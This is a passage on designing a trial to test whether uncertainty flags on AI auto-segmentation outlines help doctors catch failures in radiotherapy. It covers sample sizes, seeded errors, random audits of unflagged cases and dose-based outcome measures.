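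Real failures may be too rare for a trial to compare reviewers with and without flags. Temple and Rowbottom, in *Gross failure rates and failure modes for a commercial AI‐based auto‐segmentation algorithm*, found extremely low rates of gross failure for organs in the head and neck. They suggest that sufficiently accurate quality checks may soon make it unnecessary for humans to inspect every outline. If doctors caught 70% of failures without flags and 85% with them, a trial would need about 120 failures in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if a few doctors reviewed them all. At a 2% failure rate, 120 failures would require 6,000 outlines per group.

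Adding known errors to the normal worklist would allow a much smaller trial. The organisers would use badly outlined scans from past patients, so that no current patient was at risk. The errors should come from real software, as they did in Essen, because artificial ones may be easier to spot. Some should have low uncertainty and no flag, to test whether doctors become less careful when the software gives no warning.

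Seeded errors can't show how often the rule misses real failures, so the trial also needs a random audit of unflagged cases. Suppose the rule flags 200 of 1,000 cases, and 60 of those are failures. An expert audits 100 of the 800 unflagged cases and finds 2 more. This suggests about 16 missed failures among the 800, and a sensitivity of 60 / 76, or 79%. But with only two failures in the audit, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 52% to 97%. Auditing 500 cases and finding 10 failures would narrow it to about 67% to 89%.

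The auditors should outline the structure from scratch before they see the model's outline. If they only inspect the model's outline, they may accept the same errors as the first reviewer, and the audit will make the rule look safer than it is. Outlining from scratch takes a lot of time per case, but a hospital that continued the audit after the trial could spread the work over a year and still notice a large rise in missed failures.

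The main outcomes would be the doctors' total time, including time spent on false alarms, and the accuracy of the final outline against an independent reference. Reporting how much of each error remained after review would show whether a flag led to a full correction or a token one. For radiotherapy, the trial should also calculate the dose that the plan made from the reviewed outline would deliver to the reference outline. When Arjmandi and colleagues made a new plan for each set of outlines, all the plans met the hospital's criteria, but a plan can meet every limit for the outline it was designed around and still miss part of the prostate. When they instead kept the plan made for the reference outlines and recalculated the dose to the volumes based on the edited ones, coverage was significantly lower for both oncologists.
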